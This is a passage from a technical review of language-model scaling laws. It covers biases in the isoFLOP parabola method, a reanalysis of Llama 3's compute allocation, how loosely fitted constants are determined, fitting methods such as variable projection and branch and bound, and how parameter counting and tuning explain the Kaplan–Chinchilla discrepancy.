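Czech and colleagues simulated two versions of this mistake. In one, they centred every grid on three times the optimal token count. In the other, the centre drifted from the true optimum at the smallest budget to three times the optimum at the largest. They fitted budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^24. The table gives the resulting error in the recommended number of tokens, again using the published 2022 formula without noise.

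| Grid width | Centred grids | All centres at 3 times the optimum | Centres drifting to 3 times the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2× | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% |
| ±4× | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| ±8× | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| ±16× | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |

Wide grids make the lopsidedness worse, while bad centring affects narrow grids more. A ±2× grid centred at three times the optimum runs from 1.5 to 6 times the optimum, so it does not contain the minimum. The ±16× grid in the third column gives a near-perfect result only because two errors of opposite sign happen to cancel.

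Drift is more harmful than a constant offset, even though it displaces the grids less on average. A constant offset shifts all the minima by the same factor, but drift shifts the later ones more, which tilts the line through them and changes the fitted exponent. The error therefore keeps growing as the budget increases. Czech and colleagues see signs of both problems in the isoFLOP plots of DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, but do not quantify them.

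### Deadweight compute loss

A 5% error in tokens sounds harmless, and a 60% error sounds serious. To compare them, Czech and colleagues convert each error into compute. Suppose that a method recommends D̂ tokens for a budget C:

1. The budget fixes the model size at N = C/(6D̂).
2. The loss formula gives the loss of that model, which is higher than the best loss available for C.
3. Inverting the formula for the best split gives the smaller budget, C_eq, that would have reached the same loss.

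The deadweight compute loss is C − C_eq, usually quoted as a share of C. The name comes from economics, where a deadweight loss is the value lost when a price is distorted.

Steps 2 and 3 need a loss formula with all its constants. The parabola method doesn't produce one, so Czech and colleagues take theirs from a parametric fit. That fit therefore scores zero by construction, and the measure gives the penalty for disagreeing with it, which will be wrong if the fit is wrong.

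### The Llama 3 reanalysis

The largest real case is Llama 3 405B. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, fitted parabolas and extrapolated the minima to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3,800 times the largest budget in the experiment (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The extrapolation gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

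Meta's published power law, 0.29 × C^0.53, gives only 10.5 trillion tokens at that budget because the exponent was rounded too much, as DeepMind's β was. Czech and colleagues read the individual runs off Meta's plot, repeated the parabola fits, and got an exponent of 0.5368. With that exponent, the law gives nearly 16 trillion tokens, so their reconstruction seems faithful.

Compared with a parametric fit to the same runs, the parabola method overestimates the best token count by about 60%. Under the parametric fit, the optimum would be around 10 trillion tokens and a model with over 600 billion parameters. Using the parabola method's token count instead wastes 6.5% of the compute budget, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

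Czech and colleagues estimate this cost at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. They assume $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 50% of its peak speed, but at that price, 6.5% of the run would cost $1.4 million only if each chip sustained its full peak speed of about 980 trillion operations per second. Meta reports about 400 trillion, or 41% of peak. At that speed and the same hourly price, the cost is about $3.4 million, with an interval from $1 million to $7 million, or roughly 2% to 14% of the budget.

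The mechanisms described above explain little of this loss. Czech and colleagues simulated an experiment on their fitted Llama 3 surface, using narrow grids that drifted to three times the optimum, and the resulting error wasted only 0.2% of the budget. The exponents of that surface are nearly equal, so lopsidedness hardly matters. The same simulation wasted 8.0% of the budget on the surface of an audio and text model and 10.1% on that of a sparse multimodal model, where the exponents differ much more.

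The rest of the Llama 3 error comes from defects in the actual runs. Czech and colleagues removed suspect data in stages and found that two filters accounted for nearly all of the improvement. One dropped runs far out on the longer side of an off-centre grid, and the other dropped whole budgets at which the fitted parabola was not clearly curved. When the curvature is close to zero, small errors in the losses can put the fitted minimum almost anywhere. After filtering, the parabola method nearly matched the parametric fit to the unfiltered runs, and the deadweight loss was negligible.

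Much of the error therefore looks like noise on flat curves, which is hard to separate from bias with a single experiment. Meta noticed that its isoFLOP curves became flatter around the minimum as the budget grew, and took this as a sign that the exact split between model size and training data mattered little. But flatness also makes the minima at the largest budgets the least certain, and those minima have the most influence on an extrapolation. In simulations with equal exponents, perfect centring and realistic noise, the parabola method's estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of the parametric fit's.

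### The same test on DeepMind's runs

For the Chinchilla runs, the deadweight compute loss at a budget of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP is 37.9%, or 12.5% after quality control. With exponents like those of the refits, these losses correspond to models that are too large or too small by factors of about 3 and about 1.8, respectively.

These figures probably exaggerate the error in DeepMind's own parabolas. DeepMind had the exact losses, whereas Czech and colleagues used Epoch AI's reconstruction, which read them off a colour scale. This blurs the flat region where the parabola's minimum has to be located.

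The choice of parametric fit matters even more here. Czech and colleagues also refitted the formula to the 217 reconstructed runs below 10^21 FLOP, using several versions of the parametric method. They got E between 1.83 and 1.91, β between 0.41 and 0.46, and an allocation exponent a of 0.56 to 0.57, compared with Epoch's 0.513. These values are close to Epoch's fit with the five outliers kept. At Chinchilla's budget, they imply an optimal model size of roughly 110 to 125 billion parameters, well above Epoch's 72 billion.

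Measured against the largest of these, Epoch's recommendation would waste about 11% of the budget, nearly as much as the filtered parabolas. Two parametric fits to nearly the same data can therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from a parabola. Mlodozeniec and Frei found similar ambiguity in the Llama 3 runs, so the $1.4 million estimate also depends on which fit is assumed to be correct.

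*ScAn-Bench* (2026) offers a check that doesn't depend on a fitted loss formula. It replaces real training runs with a statistical predictor trained on 4,524 checkpoints of language models with up to a billion parameters. The study sampled runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and tried to predict the best model size at 20 times that budget. A power law fitted directly to model size against compute predicted it reliably, as did the parametric formula, and isoFLOP sampling was among the designs that worked. This is reassuring for modest extrapolations, but Gopher's budget was 190 times DeepMind's largest isoFLOP budget.

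### How much the agreement is worth

The check is still evidence against the 2022 constants. On noise-free data generated from them, centred grids would have raised the best size for Gopher's budget only from 40 to about 42 billion parameters. Grids centred on too much text would have lowered it, away from the parabola method's 63 billion. The method's built-in biases therefore can't explain the 2022 disagreement, and Epoch was right to treat it as a sign of a problem with the constants.

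The agreement is weaker support for the new constants. With an error as large as the one on the Llama 3 data, the parabola method could have returned anything from about 40 to 100 billion parameters, a range that includes both the old answer and the new one. The envelope method's estimate of 67 billion adds support because it involves no parabola. But all three methods used the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, so a fault in those runs would affect them all. The shared data matters less for the narrower question of whether the optimizer stopped too early, since the other two methods don't use that optimizer.

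Agreement on the allocation exponent alone is even weaker evidence, because a constant error in every fitted minimum doesn't change the exponent. Two methods can therefore both give an exponent of 0.5 but different optimal model sizes. Researchers still cite such agreement as confirmation. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, reports that all three approaches give exponents near 0.5, in line with the 2022 result. The exponent does seem robust to the shape of the fitted curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* replaced the parabola with a curve derived from its own loss formula, applied it to 323 runs and got 0.52 for model size and 0.48 for tokens.

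Even without errors, the parabola method would test only the allocation, which doesn't depend on E. The evidence for Epoch's E of 1.82 over DeepMind's 1.69 comes entirely from how well the formula fits the measured losses.

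## How tightly the training runs determine the constants

How strongly the losses support Epoch AI's higher floor depends on how much worse other constants fit them. Some very different constants fit almost as well, because different combinations of floor and exponents can give similar predictions for the training runs and separate only beyond the largest run.

Two invented curves show the effect. They give the loss in nats as L = 1.70 + 1.30C^(−0.150) and L = 1.80 + 1.20C^(−0.172), where C is compute relative to the smallest run and the first term is the floor. The runs cover a 500-fold range of compute, as DeepMind's isoFLOP experiments did.

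| Compute relative to the smallest run | Loss, floor 1.70 | Loss, floor 1.80 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 |
| 22 | 2.518 | 2.505 | 0.013 |
| 500 (largest run) | 2.212 | 2.212 | 0 |
| 150,000 (300 times the largest run) | 1.918 | 1.954 | 0.037 |

Within the range of the runs, the curves differ by at most about half a percent, roughly the average error of Epoch AI's own refit. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the gap is still only 0.037 nat, but the upper curve predicts that reaching the lower curve's loss would take 4.9 times as much compute.

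### Steep and flat directions

Each choice of the five constants is a point in a five-dimensional space and has a fitting error. Near the best fit, the error surface is shaped like a bowl. A small step from the bottom raises the error by half the curvature in that direction times the square of the step's length, so if the curvature is tiny, even a long step barely raises the error.

Czech and colleagues found a condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, of about 3.5 × 10^11. They used losses calculated from a made-up formula with exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, for 15 model sizes at each of five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. The curvatures ranged from about 8 × 10^−6 in the flattest direction, along A and B, to 3 × 10^6 in the steepest, along the exponents. A step in the flattest direction can therefore be about 600,000 times as long as a step in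 the steepest direction before it worsens the fit by the same amount.

Part of this imbalance comes from the units. With the 2022 constants and a one-billion-parameter model, adding 0.01 to α lowers the predicted loss by 0.067 nat, while adding 0.01 to A raises it by 0.000009 nat. The fitting error depends on the squares of such changes, so the effects of these two steps on it differ by a factor of nearly 60 million. Searching over log A and log B removes this part of the imbalance.

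The rest comes from trade-offs between the constants, which a change of units doesn't remove. These trade-offs slow the optimizer down and limit how precisely the data can determine the constants. Even if the optimizer had reached the true minimum, a little noise in the losses could have moved the best fit a long way along the flat directions, where the constants change together with little effect on the fit.

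### Variable projection

Czech and colleagues solve the optimizer's problem by searching only over the exponents, a method called variable projection. It has four steps:

1. Choose a pair of exponents, α and β.
2. Calculate N^−α and D^−β for every run.
3. Find the E, A and B that minimize the squared errors of E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β. This is an ordinary linear regression with an intercept and two predictors, so it has an exact solution.
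4. Score the pair of exponents by the error that remains, then move to a better pair.

Searching over only the two exponents cuts the condition number to about 11 and allows a finer grid of starting points. With 1,024 starting points, the grid has 32 values of each exponent, compared with four values of each constant in a search over all five.

Czech and colleagues simulated 9,216 noisy sets of training runs and fitted each one with five methods to test how noise affects the fits. The table gives each method's largest error in the allocation exponent a. The researchers emphasize the worst case because a laboratory usually runs its scaling experiments only once.

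| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| Parabola method | 716% |
| Search over five constants from one random start | 296% |
| Search over five constants from a grid of starts, squared errors | 74% |
| The same with the 2022 log-sum-exp form and log losses | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

These conditions were harsh. The simulated exponents differed by a factor of three, the grids drifted off centre, and the noise was 0.05 to 0.2 nat, compared with the 0.01 to 0.05 that Czech and colleagues used elsewhere to match real experiments. Variable projection was about as accurate as the 2022 formulation in typical cases, and its advantage is that it rarely fails badly.

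Variable projection searches almost perfectly but still gave an error of 34%. A condition number of 11 means that the fitting objective curves by similar amounts in every direction over the two exponents, but the curvature can still be small in all of them. If the training runs contain little information about the exponents, solving exactly for the other constants doesn't add any.

Variable projection also doesn't apply directly to DeepMind's 2022 objective, which uses log losses and a Huber penalty. The logarithm of a sum is not linear in E, A and B, and the Huber penalty is not a squared error, so step 3 no longer has a simple exact solution. Czech and colleagues switch to squared errors in the loss itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei say that log losses gave them better extrapolations, though they offer this only as an anecdotal observation.

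The constants depend on the objective used to fit them. When Czech and colleagues refit the formula to 217 Chinchilla runs, the loss floor was 1.91 with squared errors, 1.89 with log losses and 1.83 with a Huber penalty. Each fit is the best by its own measure, and the data don't determine which measure to use.

### Near-equal fits on four sets of runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei (October 2026) measured how far near-equal fits can diverge on real data. They call the problem the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many models that explain the same data about equally well. They took four published scaling ladders and fitted the five-constant formula to each:

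| Scaling ladder | Runs | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, from Epoch AI's reconstruction | 123 | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3, read off Meta's plot | 133 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Apple's models trained on DCLM, a public web collection | 149 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Delphi, an open suite of models from the Marin project | 81 | 3.6 × 10^20 |

For each ladder, they first ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points and recorded the fitting error it reached. Among all sets of constants that fitted equally well or better, they then searched for the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest run's compute, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. The two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed 14-fold on the ladder where they agreed most closely and 146-fold on the ladder where they agreed least.

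Three hundred times the largest budget in the Chinchilla runs is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1.6 times what Gopher used. Meta extrapolated from its Llama 3 experiments to 3,800 times their largest budget.

Large differences in compute correspond to small differences in loss. Under Epoch AI's constants, multiplying Gopher's compute budget by 14 lowers the predicted loss by 0.06 nat, and multiplying it by 146 lowers it by 0.09 nat. If the curves for the four ladders are similarly flat, the rival fits' predictions of a future model's loss differ by less than 0.1 nat. The choice of fit would then matter less for predicting the loss at a given budget than for estimating the budget needed to reach a given loss.

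The 14-fold to 146-fold range reflects both how loosely the training runs determine the constants and how imperfect the standard fits were. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, so on at least one ladder a fit could match the standard one without fitting the data well. A denser grid of starting points usually narrowed the range of rival forecasts.

Nearly all runs fall in the linear part of the Huber penalty, so a fit whose objective is 2% above the minimum has an average error about 2% larger. If the errors of different runs are independent and follow the Laplace distribution that this penalty implies, a rough calculation with 123 runs and five constants gives a 95% confidence region that includes fits up to about 5% above the minimum. A standard fit 2% above the minimum is therefore as credible as the best one, and a fit 180% above it isn't credible.

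By the same calculation, DeepMind's unrounded constants are not among the near-equal fits. The threshold for Epoch AI's 240 runs is about 2%, and DeepMind's constants were about 20% above the refit. Constants near Epoch AI's own remain possible, including some that would give noticeably different forecasts.

To separate ambiguity from poor optimization, Mlodozeniec and Frei also built an artificial example. They generated ten losses between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP from a curve whose slope changes partway, added 2% noise and fitted a floor plus one power law in compute. Two fits had errors within 0.12% of each other, yet at 3 × 10^23 FLOP they differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed for a given loss. Poor optimization did not cause this gap. However, the researchers designed the curve so that several different laws would fit it well, and the data did not come from a law of the fitted form. The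 example shows that fits with nearly equal errors can diverge this much, but not how much they usually do.

### Finding the best fit by elimination

Calculating the 2% to 180% range requires the lowest possible fitting error, which a local optimizer can't prove it has found. Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, which finds the best answer by ruling out regions of the search space that can't contain it.

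The method starts from their rewritten formula, in which the size of each term at the smallest scale in the data replaces A or B. Mlodozeniec and Frei also replace α with e^−α and β with e^−β. In this form, raising any of the five constants raises the predicted loss of every run or leaves it unchanged. The search then works as follows:

1. Take a box, meaning a range of values for each of the five constants. The first box covers the whole search space.
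2. Calculate every run's predicted loss twice, with all constants at the bottom of their ranges and with all at the top. Every other choice in the box gives a prediction between these two.
3. Compare each measured loss with its interval. If the measured loss lies inside, the box might fit that run perfectly. If it lies outside, the distance to the interval is an error that no choice in the box can avoid.
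4. Average the penalties for the unavoidable errors. No set of constants in the box can have a lower fitting error than this average.
5. Calculate the actual fitting error at the two corners, and keep the best fit found so far.
6. Discard the box if its lower limit is no better than the best fit found. Otherwise, cut it in half along its widest side and return both halves to the list.
7. Continue with the box that has the smallest lower limit. Stop when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of that limit.

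Suppose a run ended at 2.50 nats and the constants in a box predict between 2.60 and 2.80. Every set of constants in the box then overshoots this run by at least 4%. If the same happens for many runs, the search can discard the box without checking individual sets of constants inside it. Smaller boxes have narrower intervals, so the limits get tighter as the search continues.

This proves that no constants in the initial box fit better than the fit found by more than the tolerance. Mlodozeniec and Frei chose that box to contain the whole range of the 2022 grid.

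A variant finds the range of forecasts. It orders the boxes by the highest loss they could predict at the target scale, discards those that can't fit the data well enough, and stops when the top box contains only good fits. A mirror-image search finds the lowest forecast. This is fast for three constants, where each end of the range took at most 45 seconds, but too expensive for five. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the work by 8 with three constants and by 32 with five. The published results therefore have different standing:

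| Result | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fits lie 2% to 180% above the lowest fitting error | Four real ladders, five constants | Certified by branch and bound |
| Range of forecasts from all fits within 1% of the best | Artificial data, three constants | Certified by branch and bound |
| 14-fold to 146-fold differences in compute | Four real ladders, five constants | Local search from 20 starting points |

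The local search found fits with these forecasts, so the true range is at least this wide. The certificates cover only the fit to a given set of losses. Each loss comes from a single training run, and repeating the runs with different random seeds would give slightly different losses and a different best fit.

### How researchers fit scaling laws in practice

Since many fits are nearly equal, the published one depends partly on choices that researchers often leave out of their papers. *(Mis)Fitting* surveyed 51 studies and counted what each had reported:

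| Reported in the paper | Studies, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with fitted numbers | 45 |
| The training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the team evaluated the models | 29 |
| How the team fitted the curve | 28 |
| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| The models' scores or saved checkpoints | 17 |

Fitting methods vary widely among the studies that describe them. Some teams use L-BFGS with a Huber penalty, as DeepMind did. Others use linear regression, grid search without an optimizer, or optimizers normally used to train neural networks, such as Adam. Starting points include full grids, random samples, the single best point of a grid, and constants from earlier papers. Many teams take logarithms and fit a straight line, which gives more weight to errors at small values. Most studies that report their number of data points used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the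 51 studies trained a model with more than two billion parameters.

When the survey team refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs starting from DeepMind's published constants, the search returned nearly the same constants, but the full grid of 4,500 starting points found a better fit. An optimizer that starts in a flat region tends to stay there, so a replication that starts from the original constants can seem to confirm them.

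Forcing α and β to be equal also gave a law much closer to the 2022 one. The team fitted all 245 runs, including five outliers that raise β, so the constraint probably cancels some of the outliers' effect. Switching between squared errors, absolute errors and Huber penalties changed the law less than most of the other changes did, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely.

In the most telling test, the team fitted the formula first to only the runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter and then to only those with at least 22, so both subsets excluded the rule of thumb of 20. Above 10^22 FLOP, each fit put the optimum within the range of its own data, below 18 for the low-ratio runs and above 22 for the high-ratio runs. Removing the largest models also shifted the optimum a lot.

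### Why one ratio of tokens to parameters is not enough

Each constant depends most on a particular kind of run, and *Practical Scaling Laws* lists these kinds for a related formula. Runs with both a large model and a lot of text determine the floor, E. A series of model sizes trained on plenty of text determines A and α, and a series of text lengths with a large model determines B and β. In each series, one term is small enough that the other can be measured.

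Runs near the compute-optimal split don't have this property, because at the optimum the two terms are about equal in size. The problem is worst if every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, k. Then D = kN, and the formula becomes

L = E + A·N^−α + B·k^−β·N^−β.

Both terms now depend on N alone. If α and β are equal, the formula reduces to

L = E + ψ·N^−α, with ψ = A + B·k^−α.

The runs can determine ψ but not how it divides into A and B. Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. The pair A = 500 and B = 1,000 gives ψ = 850, and so does the pair A = 200 and B = 1,856, so both predict the same loss for every run. But when the exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), which is about 7 for the first pair and about 580 for the second. Even a perfect fit to runs that all use the same ratio would therefore give no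 information about which ratio is best.

If the exponents differ, the two terms shrink at different rates, so the runs can in principle separate them. But between a model of 70 million parameters and one of 16 billion, the ratio of the two terms changes by only 34% with the unrounded 2022 exponents and only 10% with Epoch AI's. The noise in the losses easily hides changes this small.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that when every training run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the condition number for A and B grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. For the published gap of 0.06 and the paper's 14 model sizes, the condition number is between 1,000 and 10,000. The confidence interval for A is about 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ.

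Kricheli and colleagues also derived a test that researchers can apply before training any models. It measures how much k^−β varies across the planned ratios of tokens to parameters, because k^−β sets the weight of the data term relative to the parameter term. The target is a condition number of at most 100. With β = 0.28, k^−β is 0.43 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.19 at 400, and splitting 20 runs evenly between these two ratios passes the test. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail it, although the exact condition number for ten of the team's model sizes is 80, which meets the target. The team therefore recommends calculating the exact value before deciding.

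By the same formula, ratios of 1 and 20 would pass more easily than ratios of 20 and 400, and the runs would need far less compute. But runs with very little text often behave strangely, like the five outliers in the reconstructed Chinchilla data, so the runs that most influence the data term are also some of the least trustworthy.

DeepMind's own experiment, with ratios from 0.036 to 341 tokens per parameter, passes this test by a factor of more than five. Of the 24 published designs that Kricheli and colleagues checked, 11 pass. Passing means that the runs are enough to distinguish A from B reasonably well when the exponents are known, but it doesn't guarantee good estimates of E or the exponents. This is why the Chinchilla runs can pass and still allow many fits that are almost equally good.

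To test the theory, the team trained about 1,900 small models with between 5 and 77 million parameters on five collections of text. In one design, every run used one of 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other design combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, so the ratio varied freely. The team fitted four scaling laws, including the Chinchilla formula, to the runs from each design and predicted the losses of models just outside the range of those runs.

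The fixed-ratio design fitted its own runs better, but its average error on the held-out models was 0.237 nat, compared with 0.156 for the free grid. The free grid had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, but these comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same trained models with 30 different random seeds for the optimizer. The free grid also had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations of text, law and number of passes through the text, which is more informative.

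The advantage was smaller in the other tests. In a preliminary experiment with ratios of 10 to 15, the free grid did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. The team also reanalysed equal-sized subsets of ten public collections of training runs, and the free grids did better in about half of the comparisons. Those collections contained no subsets with just one ratio, where the theory predicts the largest difference. The evidence therefore strongly supports avoiding a single ratio or a narrow range of ratios, but only weakly supports the claim that a full grid always beats several well-spaced ratios.

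Better predictions of the loss don't guarantee better constants. After three passes through Wikipedia, the fixed-ratio fit of the Chinchilla formula implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the free-grid fit implied C^0.68. The free-grid fit also put the loss floor at zero, the lowest value the optimizer allowed, which can't be the true entropy of English text.

Adding terms to the formula makes its constants harder to determine. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) analyses a law with a floor and three power laws in model size, and shows that a narrow range of sizes can't reliably determine its seven constants. It proposes either widening the range of sizes or fitting a simpler law with three constants.

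### Choosing runs that narrow the uncertainty

A team with limited compute can also pick its runs one at a time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, keep several plausible fits and choose the next run by how much it should reduce the disagreement among them at the target scale, relative to the compute it needs. With about 10% of the training compute, their forecasts often came close to those from the complete set of runs. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, stop unpromising models early and report savings of up to 98.7%.

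In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) fitted a three-constant law with as little as 1% of the compute. Even at 10^29 FLOP, their predicted losses stayed within about 1.6% of the full-data fit on average. But the full-data fit may itself be one of many that match the data almost equally well. For a loss of 2 nats, 1.6% is about 0.03 nat, nearly the gap between the two invented curves that differed almost fivefold in compute.

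## Doubts about the inputs: counting parameters and tuning the runs

The refits so far take each model's parameter count and the loss it reached as given. But the parameter count depends on which weights researchers include, and the loss depends on how well they tuned the run. These choices explain most of the gap between the 2022 advice and that of Kaplan and colleagues, who had told developers to spend most extra compute on larger models.

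### Three counts for the same models

The 2022 paper lists 50 models with their dimensions and parameter counts, and Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the counts from the dimensions. Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are in three places. The embedding table holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, the attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, and the feed-forward layers process each position separately. The standard count is

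V·d + K·(4·d·k·h + 2·d·f),

where V is the vocabulary size, d the width of the model, K the number of layers, k the size of an attention head, h the number of heads and f the width of the feed-forward layers. For the smallest model, this gives 16.5 million parameters in the embedding table, 8.4 million in attention and 16.8 million in the feed-forward layers, or 42 million in total. The 2022 paper lists 44 million.

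The listed and standard parameter counts disagree for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Replacing the 4 in the standard formula with a 5, as if each attention layer had a fifth weight matrix, reproduces 44 of the 50 listed counts. For those 44 models, the listed and standard counts differ by less than 8%. Five of the other six would match to within a million parameters if the listed number of layers were off by one or two. One of these five is the model with the 15.2% discrepancy, which is listed with 20 layers but would match with 22. The listed parameter counts are therefore probably right, and misprinted layer counts explain the largest discrepancies.

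The constants barely changed when Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the formula with each set of counts. This is expected, because a 2.4% increase in A compensates for counts that are all 7% too high, and the standard error of A is about 26%. The optimal ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For each tenfold increase in compute, it fell by 1.2 with the listed counts and by 0.6 with the standard ones, a difference well within the uncertainty.

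### Four deliberate distortions

The team distorted the standard parameter counts in four ways and refitted the formula each time to find out how wrong the counts would have to be to matter.

| Distortion of N | Range tested | Constants that change | Optimal tokens per parameter as compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by c | 0.001 to 1,000 | A, by a factor of c^α | Flat, but shifted by a factor of about 1/c |
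| Add c | −40 million to +40 million | α, from 0.199 to 0.481, with A and E | Falls if c is negative, rises if c is positive |
| Stretch or compress the range of sizes by a power s | 0.32 to 3.2 | α, which becomes 0.347/s, with A | Rises if s is below 1, falls if s is above 1 |
| Multiply each count by a random factor | Errors from about 1% to more than twentyfold | All become less certain, and α drifts down | Roughly flat, but higher and much less certain |

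Doubling every parameter count does almost no harm. The constant A rises by a factor of 2^0.35, or 1.27, and the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters halves, because the same run is still best but its parameter count has doubled. Anyone who counts parameters as the original researchers did will still choose the right model.

Adding a constant does more damage because it affects small models most. An extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model but adds only 0.3% to the largest. If the true parameter term shrinks as N^−α, its exponent measured against the inflated count N + c is

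α × (N + c)/N.

For c = 40 million, this exponent is almost 2α for the smallest model and almost exactly α for the largest. The fit uses a single exponent for all the models, so its estimate is too high. The fitted formula then applies that exponent to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, for which 40 million is a negligible error.

The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows only if α and β are equal. The additive distortion moves α but barely changes β, so it changes how the ratio scales with compute. With β at Epoch AI's value of 0.366, every tenfold increase in compute would halve the ratio if α were 0.199 and raise it by about 37% if α were 0.481.

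The accompanying rise in E, from 1.565 to 1.897, is large for loss forecasts, though Schaeffer and colleagues call it gentle. The difference of 0.33 nat is about twice Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under Epoch AI's constants. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that A rises about 2.5 times, but they probably meant 2.5 orders of magnitude, because with so large a change in α, A must rise more than a hundredfold to keep the predictions about the same.

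The stretching distortion replaces each count N with μ(N/μ)^s, where μ is the geometric mean of all the counts. If s is above 1, large models look larger than they are and small ones smaller. The fitted α was almost exactly 0.347/s, which again tilts the ratio because β does not change. But even s = 1.1 would require the miscount to change by about 80% between the smallest and the largest model. An error that grew by 15% over the same range would give an s of about 1.02 and lower α by less than 0.01.

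Random errors in the parameter counts weaken the apparent link between model size and loss, which lowers the fitted α. When a typical count was wrong by a factor of more than 20, the data could hardly determine A and α. The errors also raised the optimal ratio and made its interval about ten times wider.

### Why leaving out the embeddings changed the exponent

The error in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law wastes a larger share of compute as the budget grows. They found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. At 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, within the range of their experiments, their law gives a model of 1.3 billion parameters, and Epoch AI's refit gives 0.8 billion. At Gopher's budget, their law gives about 800 billion parameters, and the refit gives 72 billion. If the refit is right,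 following their law wastes only about 9% of the compute at the smaller budget but about 85% at Gopher's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes the same pattern, with the two rules about equally efficient at the scales that Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverging beyond them.

Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table from their parameter counts and compute because models of different depths then fell on a single curve of loss against size. Pearce and Song (2024) showed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that this choice, together with the small size of the models, is enough to turn an exponent near 0.5 into one near 0.73.

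Let M be the number of parameters outside the embedding table. A transformer with K layers of width d has M ≈ 12Kd². If the width stays at about 40 times the number of layers, M is proportional to d³. The embedding table has V·d entries, so it grows only as the cube root of M, and the total is

N = M + ωM^(1/3).

Pearce and Song fitted ω = 47,491 to the models in the 2022 paper. Raising M by 1% therefore raises N by only s%, where

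s = (M^(2/3) + ω/3) / (M^(2/3) + ω).

This is about 1/3 for tiny models, which are nearly all embedding table, and approaches 1 for large ones. Now suppose that the Chinchilla formula is true for N, but a researcher measures size as M and compute as 6MD. The balance condition for the best split becomes

s·αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The parameter exponent is in effect sα instead of α, so for tiny models the allocation exponent is β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76 with Epoch AI's constants. For very large models it is the usual 0.51. In between it rises above both, because s increases with M: as the embedding table's share shrinks, each further increase in M adds more to the total. Pearce and Song's formula gives these values:

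| Parameters outside the embedding table | Share of all parameters in the table | Exponent of best model size against compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

Kaplan and colleagues' models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so their single exponent was an average over this curve. Pearce and Song simulated the training curves of 20 models across that range and applied the envelope method. They got an exponent of 0.78 from Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 from the unrounded 2022 constants. The simulation also roughly reproduces Kaplan and colleagues' other main result, that loss falls as C^−0.057. A power law without a floor, fitted to the simulated losses, gives an exponent of −0.066 to −0.069.

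The simulation assumes that the Chinchilla formula holds for models with fewer than a thousand parameters outside the embeddings, although the smallest model in the 2022 list has 44 million. It shows that the two studies are compatible, but not that embeddings caused the gap. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. The models were tiny and saw only 16 tokens of text at a time. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found much the same with two-layer models and passages of 100 tokens. The exponent was 0.742 when embeddings were left out of the count, and model and data grew nearly equally when they were included.

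### Warmup, decay and tuning

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' setup and then changed one part of it at a time. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. The last column shows each result extrapolated to 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, about the compute used to train Chinchilla.

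| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Best model at Chinchilla's compute (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
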